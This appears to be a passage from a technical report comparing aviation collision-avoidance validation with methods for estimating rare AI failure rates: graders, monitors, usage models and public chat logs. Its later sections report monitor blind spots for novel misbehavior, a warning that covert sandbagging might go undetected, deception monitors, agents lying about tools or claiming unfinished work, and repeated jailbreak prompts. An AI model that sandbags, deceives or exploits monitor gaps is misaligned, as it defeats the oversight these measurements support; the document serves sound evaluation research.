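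Stroeve found signs of such over-tuning in how validation studies treat altitude errors. These studies usually simulate an encounter with perfect altitude measurements, then add a random error to the final vertical gap. In reality, the error is there from the start and can change the advisory. In one of Stroeve's encounters, ACAS Xa with perfect measurements told a descending pilot to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With sensor errors, it could instead tell the pilot to descend faster, which led to an NMAC.

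Simulating altitude errors throughout the encounter raised the estimated NMAC probability by these amounts:

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The increases are larger for ACAS Xa, which Stroeve suggests may be due to over-tuning. The 63% increase is less alarming than it looks because ACAS Xa had few NMACs in turning encounters to begin with. Stroeve designed all the encounters to come within NMAC range and did not weight them by how often they occur, so the percentages can't be used to correct a collision rate.

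Eurocontrol's validation is a partly independent check because its encounter model used new radar data from six European air traffic organizations. But the model was adapted from Lincoln Laboratory's, and Stroeve lists this validation among those that added altitude errors only at the end. The validation is therefore good evidence that the advantage of ACAS Xa holds in European traffic, but weaker evidence that it would hold with more realistic sensors and pilots.

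### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation is an inefficient way to find out how a very safe system fails, so engineers used to construct difficult cases by hand. Chludzinski (1999) analyzed about two million simulated encounters with maneuvers timed to create the worst situations for TCAS. Adaptive stress testing, the closest thing in aviation to red-teaming, automates this work by searching for the most likely path to a failure. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X.

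The search controls whatever is random in the simulation. In these experiments, that was how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. It tries to solve

maximize Π p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the encounter ending in an NMAC

where xₜ is the maneuver at second t, sₜ is the situation at that moment, and p is how likely the encounter model makes that maneuver. Π means multiplying over all seconds. If one path to an NMAC requires three maneuvers with a probability of 0.1 each, and another requires a single maneuver with a probability of 0.01, the search should prefer the second, because 0.01 is greater than 0.001.

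An algorithm learns by trial and error which maneuvers to choose. It gets a reward if the encounter ends in an NMAC. Otherwise it gets a penalty that grows with the miss distance, so its score improves as the aircraft pass closer together. It also scores higher for more probable maneuvers. The algorithm needs no access to the inner workings of ACAS X.

Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, making 2,000 attempts at each situation, and found an NMAC in 18 of them. In several of these 18, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 situations. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and stayed at the same height as one another. The developers already knew of this rare problem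 and were working on it.

The 18% is the success rate of the search and can't be used as P(NMAC | encounter). Lee and colleagues chose starting situations likely to lead to an NMAC, and the algorithm then had thousands of attempts to cause one. Random simulation with the same computing time found no NMACs.

The likelihood of the path found is not a failure rate either. One of the NMACs has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but a density is not a probability, and its value changes with the units used. Even an exact probability for one path would leave out all the other paths to an NMAC. If a million paths each had a probability of one in a trillion, the total would be one in a million. We could not learn how many other paths there are by finding the most likely one.

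The method can also search for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had an NMAC and 39 on which only TCAS did. This is consistent with the Monte Carlo results, which favor ACAS X, but the ratio of 39 to 28 does not measure how much safer ACAS X is. The 28 paths were more useful for showing engineers what ACAS X gives up by alerting later. In one case, TCAS prevented the NMAC by warning both pilots earlier.

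### Pilots who respond late or not at all

In Stroeve's simulations, pilot behavior affected the NMAC probability much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa did. A late response can be worse than none. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded in the standard way and 450 feet apart when one did not respond. When that pilot responded slowly instead, an NMAC occurred because the system reversed its advisory just as the pilot began to follow the first one.

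Validation studies usually cover pilot behavior with two sets of runs, one in which both pilots respond and one in which a single pilot does not. Stroeve objects that this leaves out encounters in which neither responds. A rough calculation suggests that these could be important. Suppose that each pilot independently ignores 20% of advisories (an invented figure). Both then respond in 64% of encounters, one responds in 32% and neither does in 4%. If neither responds, TCAS has no effect and the risk ratio is 100%. With Espindle and colleagues' figures for the other two cases, the overall risk ratio is

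0.64 × 1.59% + 0.32 × 9.61% + 0.04 × 100% ≈ 8.1%

That is about five times the 1.59% for perfect compliance, and half of it comes from the 4% of encounters in which neither pilot responds.

Engineers can deal with some of this uncertainty by repeating the analysis under different assumptions. Espindle and colleagues varied the share of pilots who respond from 0 to 100% and found that keeping TCAS 7.0 was riskier than upgrading at every value. The decision to upgrade therefore did not require knowing the true share, although estimating the collision rate would.

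### New traffic and new aircraft

An encounter model describes the traffic in the data it was built from, and traffic changes. According to Eurocontrol, aircraft in Europe now fly higher than they did when the older models were built, and some descend more slowly. Airlines can also choose their routes more freely. The number of navigation points in one control center's system grew from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years. Eurocontrol built its new model because of these changes, but it did not try to model future traffic. Instead, it recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment had escaped careful validation, and finding and fixing them took more than a year.

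The standard models also cover only two aircraft at a time. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (2009), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, searched archived radar data for encounters with three or more aircraft and found them more common than expected. It extended the laboratory's methods to generate such encounters and was the first study to use an encounter model to test TCAS on them.

Aircraft that are not yet flying in large numbers have no traffic record. For these, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed hypothetical models that combine test flights, performance limits and expected flight profiles with forecasts of how many aircraft there will be. For example, Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, cruises above airliners, so it would mostly meet them while climbing or descending. Analysts can use such a model to find which assumptions about future traffic would make a system unsafe,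 but they have no real encounters to check it against.

In other cases, developers have borrowed models of existing traffic. The developers of the ACAS X version for unmanned aircraft, for example, used encounters between crewed aircraft. Some gaps remain. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Technical Documentation* has a table showing which model to use for each pairing of aircraft, and every pairing that involves air taxis has a question mark.

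### Public models and standards bodies

Lincoln Laboratory publishes the probability tables of its encounter models and has developed the software as an open-source project since 2019–2020. Outside users have found and fixed errors in it. The FAA pays for much of the work, and committees at RTCA and ASTM, another standards organization, use the models to develop requirements for collision-avoidance systems. Both standards organizations asked for models that people can understand, which is one reason the laboratory has kept the same type of Bayesian network since 2008.

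The committees have also based design decisions on the simulations. Stanford researchers used the encounter models to test advisories that tell pilots to change speed, and found them less safe and less efficient than advisories to turn, climb or descend. RTCA then left speed advisories out of a system for helicopters and air taxis. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, worked with the FAA and Eurocontrol's experts on rules that would let aircraft carry either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa.

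Shared models and definitions make results comparable and let other groups repeat the work. Lincoln Laboratory and a French company, Egis Avia, each checked samples of Eurocontrol's encounters with their own simulators. Such checks can catch programming errors but are less likely to expose an assumption that everyone shares, such as the standard pilot. Some details are also not public. The ACAS Xa standard specifies the system's algorithms but omits the probabilistic model and the costs used to compute its lookup table, so it is harder for outsiders to tell how closely the designers fitted the system to their own assumptions.

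## Deciding what counts as a failure and how it will be detected

In aviation, a computer can determine whether a simulated encounter ended in an NMAC by measuring two distances. For an AI system, someone has to describe the failure in words, and a grader then has to apply that description to each output. Both steps affect the estimated failure rate, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

### Definitions and severity

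Some failures are easier to define than others. Williams and colleagues track 20 categories at OpenAI, including "lying about tools", which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. A grader can compare the model's claim with the tool's output. For "emotional reliance", which covers encouraging harmful dependency on the model, graders have to judge where harmful dependency begins.

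For its mental health categories, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and had outside clinicians review the guides. When clinicians rated the model's responses, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters who each marked a random half of the responses as bad would agree about 50% of the time. A model grader can't match every clinician when they disagree, so the measured failure rate depends partly on whose judgment the grader imitates.

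A definition of failure also needs a severity threshold. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, using the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. Failing to correct a minor error is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. More than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a grader that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. It also provides little evidence about how well the grader separates moderate from severe, and the measured rate of severe cases depends on that distinction.

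### Output, safeguards or harm

Suppose a chatbot writes dangerous medical advice in 50 of every million replies. A filter blocks 40 of these, and one in 100 users who see the other ten follows the advice and is hurt. The failure rate per million replies is then 50 if we count the dangerous replies the model writes, 10 if we count those that get past the filter, and 0.1 if we count users hurt. Each figure is correct, but a forecast of one can't be checked against a measurement of another. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, kept OpenAI's full set of safeguards running in both their simulations and the real traffic used for comparison, so their rates describe the whole product rather than the model alone.

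Harm is the hardest of the three to count because it mostly happens outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, such as acting on them, in 0.048%. The second figure also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so the ratio of the two, 63%, is not the share of severe cases that led to harm. The second figure is also probably too low, since many people who act on bad advice never come back to tell the chatbot.

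### Choosing the exposure unit

The same count of failures gives very different rates depending on the exposure unit. Suppose a coding agent fails 120 times in a month (all numbers are invented):

| Exposure unit | Units in the month | Failures per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 12,000,000 | 1 |
| Agent task | 400,000 | 30 |
| Conversation | 200,000 | 60 |
| Agent hour | 100,000 | 120 |
| User | 20,000 | 600 |

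The unit used for the failure rate can also affect which of two versions looks safer. Suppose a new version completes the same tasks with the same 120 failures. Its rate per hour doubles if it finishes in half the time, and its rate per turn halves if it takes twice as many turns. Its rate per task doesn't change, so that rate is the better basis for comparing the two versions.

A rate per user can mean either failures per user or the share of users affected. If all 120 failures happened to 30 people, only 150 in every 100,000 users were affected. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week. Its message and user figures for suicide aren't directly comparable, because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

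A grader may have to read more text than the unit in which failures are counted. Williams and colleagues' graders label only the final reply, but some failures appear only over several turns. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The model's macro deleted entire rows, and the problem became clear only when the user ran it and complained. In another conversation, the model ended eight replies in a row with the same needless question, although any one of those replies would have looked fine on its own.

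### Looking for an equivalent of the near mid-air collision

The near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a useful precursor because it is easy to measure, much more common than a collision, and linked to collisions by a probability that engineers can estimate. Several AI measurements have the first two properties to some degree, but none yet has a well-measured link to harm.

One option is to count a monitor's alerts as failures. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so a failure rate for ordinary use would have to exclude them. Because there were no highest-level alerts, the data also can't show what share of moderate incidents become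 serious.

A decline in the user's mood is another candidate. Sheahan found that conversations with such a decline are about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. This helps reviewers decide which conversations to check, but the link is too weak for tracking mood to replace counting violations, let alone measuring harm.

To learn how often a precursor leads to harm, researchers would need to follow people after conversations that contain it and compare them with similar people who had no such conversations. If one precursor in 1,000 led to harm, they would need to follow about 100,000 cases to see 100 harms, which is enough to estimate that share to within roughly 10%. They would also need to repeat the work for new models, because a developer who trains a model to avoid the precursor might remove the phrases that graders look for while the model goes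 on confirming users' delusions. The measured rate of the precursor would then fall more than the rate of harm.

### When most flags are false

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per 100,000 outputs, and a grader catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs (its false-positive rate). Among ten million outputs, the grader would flag 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 harmless outputs. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flags would be real failures, and the raw flag rate of 10.9 per 100,000 would be about eleven times the true failure rate.

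The standard correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, appears in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) in a form suited to failure rates:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (10.9 − 10) / 0.9, or 1 per 100,000, as it should. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in the false-positive rate has a large effect:

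| Assumed false-positive rate, per 10,000 | Corrected failure rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 1.00 (true value) | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.4 |
| 1.10 | −0.1 |

An error of 10% in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or make it negative. A similar error in the sensitivity, such as assuming 80% instead of 90%, raises the estimate only to 1.1 per 100,000.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate, from which we can calculate how many human labels are needed. With the numbers above, about 50 known failures are enough to keep the error from estimating sensitivity near 5%. Getting the error from estimating the false-positive rate down to 10% would take human labels on about 120 million harmless outputs.

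Testers sometimes measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for another to avoid labeling more answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two models' answers to biology questions, and the corrected scores ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking a grader's J, which is its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. One grader's J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Even a high J is not enough when failures are rare. The grader in the example above has a J of 0.9, but its raw rate is still eleven times too high.

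### Human review of flags

Having people check the flagged outputs takes much less work. In the example, reviewers would read 1,090 outputs and keep the 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 failures in ten million outputs, which is the true rate, and the testers don't need to know the false-positive rate. But the reviewers have to be accurate. If they mistakenly confirm 5% of the 1,000 false alarms, they add 50 false alarms to the count of confirmed failures.

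Even without human review, the flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. OpenAI's self-harm grader flagged about 3.7 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. But we can't tell from the flag rate alone whether most of those flags were correct. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same grader before and after release and forecasting what it will flag. Their forecast can be checked, but it predicts the rate of flags, which may differ from the rate of failures.

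### Why missed failures are harder to measure

The ten failures that the grader missed are scattered among nearly ten million outputs it did not flag. A person who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. Testers therefore usually measure sensitivity on collections in which failures are much more common than in real use. Sheahan built such a collection from real traffic and red-teaming, with severity labels from human experts, and found that newer models made better graders, with OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforming o3 and o3 outperforming o1.

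Results from such collections depend heavily on which failures they contain. The table shows some recent measurements. The first four rows come from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 and concern a monitor that rates the severity of misbehavior.

| Grader and test material | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| OpenAI monitor, two benchmark datasets | 100% and 99.1% |
| OpenAI monitor, 21 real transcripts of severity 3 | 97.6% |
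| OpenAI monitor, 63 transcripts on the border of severity 3 | 69% |
| OpenAI monitor, severity-3 cases with their category removed from its instructions | Less than 50% |
| GPT-5 deception monitor | 84% |
| Quality gate of a food-ordering agent | 2 of 9 recurring problems, then 0 of 23 defects |

The fourth row shows results from a test of how the monitor might handle a new kind of misbehavior. The monitor still rated 95% of these cases at severity 2 or higher, but OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed more than half. The 97.6% figure comes from only 21 transcripts, each graded ten times. If people originally found those transcripts through the monitor's flags, the set could not include failures the monitor always misses.

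Reports from other sources are a useful check on a monitor because they don't depend on it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. But employees are more likely to notice obvious misbehavior, so the monitor may do worse on subtle failures.

The figure for the deception monitor comes from the GPT-5 system card, as reported by AEI, a US think tank. The monitor flagged 2.1% of the model's responses, and 81% of its flags were correct. If the accuracy figures hold for the same responses, the true rate of deception is about 2.0%, because false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the monitor's false-positive rate is about 0.4%. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses, only about one in 500 flags from a monitor with the same error rates would be correct.

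A grader can notice failures that are never counted. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automated gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate flagged only crashes, missing replies and failures of a few fixed checks. A model grader had often described the defects in its notes, but its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization. In a later set of conversations, it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice", and none of them reached the gate. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate here, because a gate that never flags a defect gives the same result however common the defect is.

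Missed failures also weaken claims that a model has no new kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues found no new kinds in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and set their detection threshold at roughly 3 per 100,000. In setting it, they assumed that their audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times. Their main evidence for this is that the audit would have caught one earlier, fairly common kind before release.

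### Grading without the model's reasoning

Some definitions of failure require access to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In OpenAI's list, "fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the reasoning indicates that it is not. A grader that sees only the answer can't tell a fabrication from an honest mistake.

Predictions may be only modestly less accurate on average when the grader cannot read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues used public chat data to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. For misalignment categories, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found factors of 3.6 and 4.0. The loss of accuracy was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the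 error was about three times as large without the reasoning.

Access to a model's reasoning helps less if the reasoning reveals less about what the model is doing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. Weaker detection could explain some of that drop. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's failures but only 60% of Astra's, and false alarms were negligible, half as many flags would mean only 25% fewer failures. Transformer, a news site covering AI, quotes OpenAI's warning that if Astra covertly sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

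## Building a model of how an AI system will be used

To turn graded test results into an incident rate, developers also need the deployment distribution, which is how often each situation comes up in use. Software engineers worked on this problem decades before chatbots existed and called their version of the distribution an operational profile.

### Operational profiles

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines an operational profile as the inputs a program receives and their relative frequencies. Testers choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies and record how long the program runs between failures. They stop once they have the confidence they need that failures are rare enough. In an example from Musa (1999), answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of a call-forwarding service's work, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. A test of 1,000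 calls would then include about 180, 170 and 150 of these, respectively.

Frequencies matter because some faults almost never cause a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

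Musa and Ackerman suggest getting the frequencies from customers and from studies of existing systems, and building usage meters into the product to show how much customers run it. If a buyer wants to verify a supplier's reliability claim, the two sides agree on a profile and draw the tests from it at random. New products have few or no usage records. Shukla, Carrington and Strooper, in *Systematic Operational Profile Development for Software Components*, combine usage data with assumptions about intended use.

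A list of frequencies leaves out the order of events. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes usage models that include this order by using Markov chains. Engineers list the states a program can be in during use, the possible moves between them and the probability of each move. A similar model of a chatbot conversation might give the probability of a user rephrasing the question, complaining or leaving after a wrong answer.

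*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational profiles to language models by giving each domain of use, such as coding or law, a weight. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of the study's reading tests and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, the expected failure rate is about 16%. If only 20% resemble the easier test, it is about 38%. The study's weights were illustrative, not based on measured use. The study also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which doesn't hold for an agent that works on one project for hours.

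### Recorded contexts and explicit models

One way to build a deployment distribution is to draw contexts at random from records of real use. Williams and colleagues draw user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep everything up to and including each message, so they don't need a list of scenarios. Each draw is 20 times as likely to come from a conversation with 20 user messages as from a conversation with one. This weighting is correct for a failure rate per turn, but a rate per conversation would require drawing whole conversations with equal probability.

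The alternative is an explicit model like the ones used in aviation, which generates new scenarios from a few chosen variables. A small model of a coding agent might have five variables with four values each:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Task type | Question about the code, bug fix, new feature, infrastructure change |
| Permissions | Read files, edit files, run commands, control live systems |
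| Secrets present | None, test passwords, a developer's passwords, passwords to live systems |
| Session length | Up to 5 turns, 6–20, 21–100, more than 100 |
| User pressure | None, mentions a deadline, keeps urging, says to skip checks |

These variables have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Giving each its own probability takes 1,023 parameters. A log of 10,000 tasks would contain fewer than ten examples per combination on average, and many combinations would not appear at all. If we treat the variables as independent, we need only 15 parameters, but then an agent answering a simple question is as likely in the model to control live systems as one changing the infrastructure.

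A chain is a compromise in which each variable depends only on the one before it. Task type needs three parameters. Each of the other four variables needs three parameters for each of the four values of the variable before it, or 12, so the total is 3 + 4 × 12 = 51.

Suppose that 10% of tasks are infrastructure changes, and that the agent controls live systems in 30% of those. When it does, passwords to live systems are present 40% of the time. Sessions with such passwords run past 100 turns 20% of the time, and in 5% of sessions that long the user says to skip checks (all numbers are invented). The probability of the whole combination is

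0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00012

or 120 per million tasks. If the agent leaks a password in 2% of these cases, they contribute 2.4 leaks per million tasks.

The chain assumes that user pressure is independent of the other variables once we know the session length. This may be wrong. People who work with passwords to live systems may be dealing with an outage, and might tell the AI system to skip checks in 25% of long sessions instead of 5%. The combination would then occur 600 times per million tasks, and the chain would underestimate its contribution by a factor of five. Letting user pressure depend on secrets as well as session length fixes this but adds 36 parameters.

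### What each approach misses

A random sample of 10,000 recorded tasks has about a 30% chance of containing no example of the 120-per-million combination. An explicit model can generate a thousand examples of it. The model can also include a permission the developer has not released yet, although someone has to guess how often users will grant it.

The same freedom produces contexts that would never occur in real use. The chain links task type to session length only through permissions and secrets, so it will generate some sessions in which a user spends more than 100 turns on one simple question. A few such sessions barely distort an overall failure rate. But if the agent behaves strangely in them, testers may spend their time on failures that no user will see.

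An explicit model also can't account for details that its variables leave out. To turn the five values above into a test, a person or another language model still has to write the code, the passwords and the user's messages, and the wording can matter more than any of the variables. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A usage model therefore needs to cover the different ways people phrase the same request and how common each one is. Recorded contexts already contain this variation, including details that no one thought to make into a variable.

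It must also be possible to measure the variables from a usage log without knowing the right answer. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested AI agents that extract official hazard statements for chemicals, and divided the chemicals into those with one statement and those with several. They note that one could not sort a usage log this way, because the number of statements is part of the answer the agent has to find. A usage model would need a substitute variable, such as the size of the molecule.

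For small logs, Tunctürk and colleagues recommend giving each kind of task a range for its share of use. If m of M logged tasks are of that kind, the range runs from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s), where s is the weight given to assumptions made before seeing the log. With s = 2, three infrastructure changes among 100 tasks give a range of 2.9% to 4.9%. That range covers only the uncertainty in the starting assumptions. Chance variation in such a small log adds more uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%.

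Limited testing can add more uncertainty to a failure estimate than not knowing how the system will be used. In the chemical example, the estimated failure rate of three agents voting together had a range 2.6 percentage points wide when the share of single-statement chemicals in use was fixed at 20%. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range to 3.8 points. Most of the uncertainty came from having tested the agents on only nine chemicals.

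### Which users, and from what period

OpenAI's forecasts use recorded contexts, but only from part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues include ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and only conversations with its "Thinking" models. They remove identifying information and leave out several kinds of use:

| Left out | What the sample therefore probably lacks |
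|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work with company data and internal documents |
| API traffic | Products that other companies build on the model, with their own instructions |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Long sessions with many tool calls |
| Temporary Chats and users who opted out | Conversations that people most want to keep private |
| Conversations with file attachments | Questions about uploaded documents and images |
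| OpenAI employees | Use by people who know the models unusually well |

Attachments are missing because the software that prepares the data could not handle them, so OpenAI could add them later. But adding users who opted out would mean overriding their choice.

Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it makes up 60% of all turns and has 10 failures per 100,000, while the rest has 40 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 22 per 100,000, more than twice the forecast of 10. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the gap, because OpenAI applies the same filters to the traffic it uses for the check.

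Developers also have to choose what period to draw conversations from. To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 conversations from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026. They compared the forecast with traffic from about six weeks later, March 12 to 26. A long period covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal effects such as school holidays, while a short, recent one is closer to how the new model will be used.

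The researchers chose long windows but later found reasons to prefer recent data. For the median category of failure, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changing use is one possible cause, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those months, and the data can't separate the two effects.

### Usage statistics that protect privacy

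Developers can publish statistics about use without releasing conversations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe Anthropic's Clio as a privacy-focused system for collecting statistics on what people do with AI. Clio uses a language model to summarize conversations, groups similar summaries, and leaves out groups that come from too few people. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also called OpenAI's published report on how different groups of people use ChatGPT the most comprehensive data of its kind in 2025.

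These statistics can supply weights for an explicit model, but they don't include contexts that testers could run. Removing small groups protects individuals, but it also removes the unusual situations in which rare failures may be concentrated. Separate totals also don't show how often two conditions occur together. If 10% of tasks are infrastructure changes and 5% have passwords to live systems present, the share with both could be anything from 0% to 5%. A developer could narrow that range by publishing a few combined totals for the variables that matter most to safety.

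### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers who want real contexts have to rely on public collections such as WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. Users didn't need an account, and the service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that mostly attracts people with a technical interest.

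Free, anonymous access affects who uses a chatbot and what they ask for. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 62% of requests were for help with writing and 7% were about coding. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about 38 times the 0.16% it flagged in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations that ChatGPT users chose to post. A few people can also account for much of one kind of use. Users at 211 addresses sent one popular prompt for bypassing the chatbot's restrictions 3,903 times.

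Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat can replace private data for forecasting failure rates. They took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data. If a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies were off by a factor of 2.44, the true rate would be either about 4 or about 24.

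Individual forecasts can be much worse than the average. Sheahan and Carroll, who extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of failure, report that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so forecasts with errors this large still show roughly which failures are common and which are rare. Predicting which of two models will do better is harder. Forecasts based on WildChat were right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

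The forecasts were worst for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6. The weakness is not surprising, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the test had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

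Newer public data also has problems. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyzes a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. One cleaning step removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses, an average of more than 200 per address. The later months still had large spikes in traffic, much of which did not look like conversation, so the study used only data from before September 2024.

Researchers also change the distribution when they select which conversations to study. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only English conversations and removed those labeled adversarial or explicit, as well as those the chatbot had refused immediately. That makes sense for studying failures in ordinary use, but a failure rate calculated from the remaining conversations would not apply to users who write in other languages or try to misuse the system.

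### What outsiders can and cannot estimate

With WildChat and access to a model, outside researchers can estimate roughly how common the more frequent chat failures are. They can also compare companies, which can't share private conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

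This agreement doesn't show that either method predicts real incident rates. Both may mostly measure general quality, and an OpenAI model might overrate other OpenAI models, although using a different OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order. Researchers have compared WildChat forecasts only with OpenAI's traffic, and WildChat itself consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so its forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' products.

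Outsiders can't estimate failure rates for agents or business products from old chats, and 100,000 conversations are too few to measure very rare failures. Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce the finished product's filters, which were running when OpenAI tested WildChat. Developers could help without releasing any conversations by testing public collections against their private data, as OpenAI did, and publishing the size of the error for each kind of failure.

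### Checking a usage model

A common check is held-out likelihood, in which modelers fit a model to part of the log and calculate how probable it makes the rest. For the coding agent, suppose the held-out part contains 100 sessions that ran for more than 100 turns with passwords to live systems present, and that users told the agent to skip checks in 25 of them. The chain predicted that this would happen in 5% of such sessions, and the version with the additional dependency predicted 25%. The second model makes these results about six billion times as probable, so it is clearly better.

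Zhao and colleagues used a similar method to see how well WildChat covers other collections. They trained a separate small language model on the opening messages in each collection and measured how well it predicted those in the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted two of the other collections, ShareGPT and Open Assistant, better than any other model not trained on them. This is good evidence that WildChat contains similar kinds of requests, but weaker evidence that it contains them in the right proportions. A model that underestimates how common a kind of request is by a factor of ten would score only slightly worse on this test, because its score on a long message depends mostly on how well it predicts each word.

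Another check is whether a classifier can tell generated contexts from real ones. A classifier that is right only half the time does no better than guessing. Williams and colleagues used this kind of test on simulated tool results in coding sessions. They showed a model a real and a simulated continuation side by side. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time, and after they improved the simulation, 49.5% of the time. The result depends on how good the classifier is, so they improved its instructions along with the simulator's.

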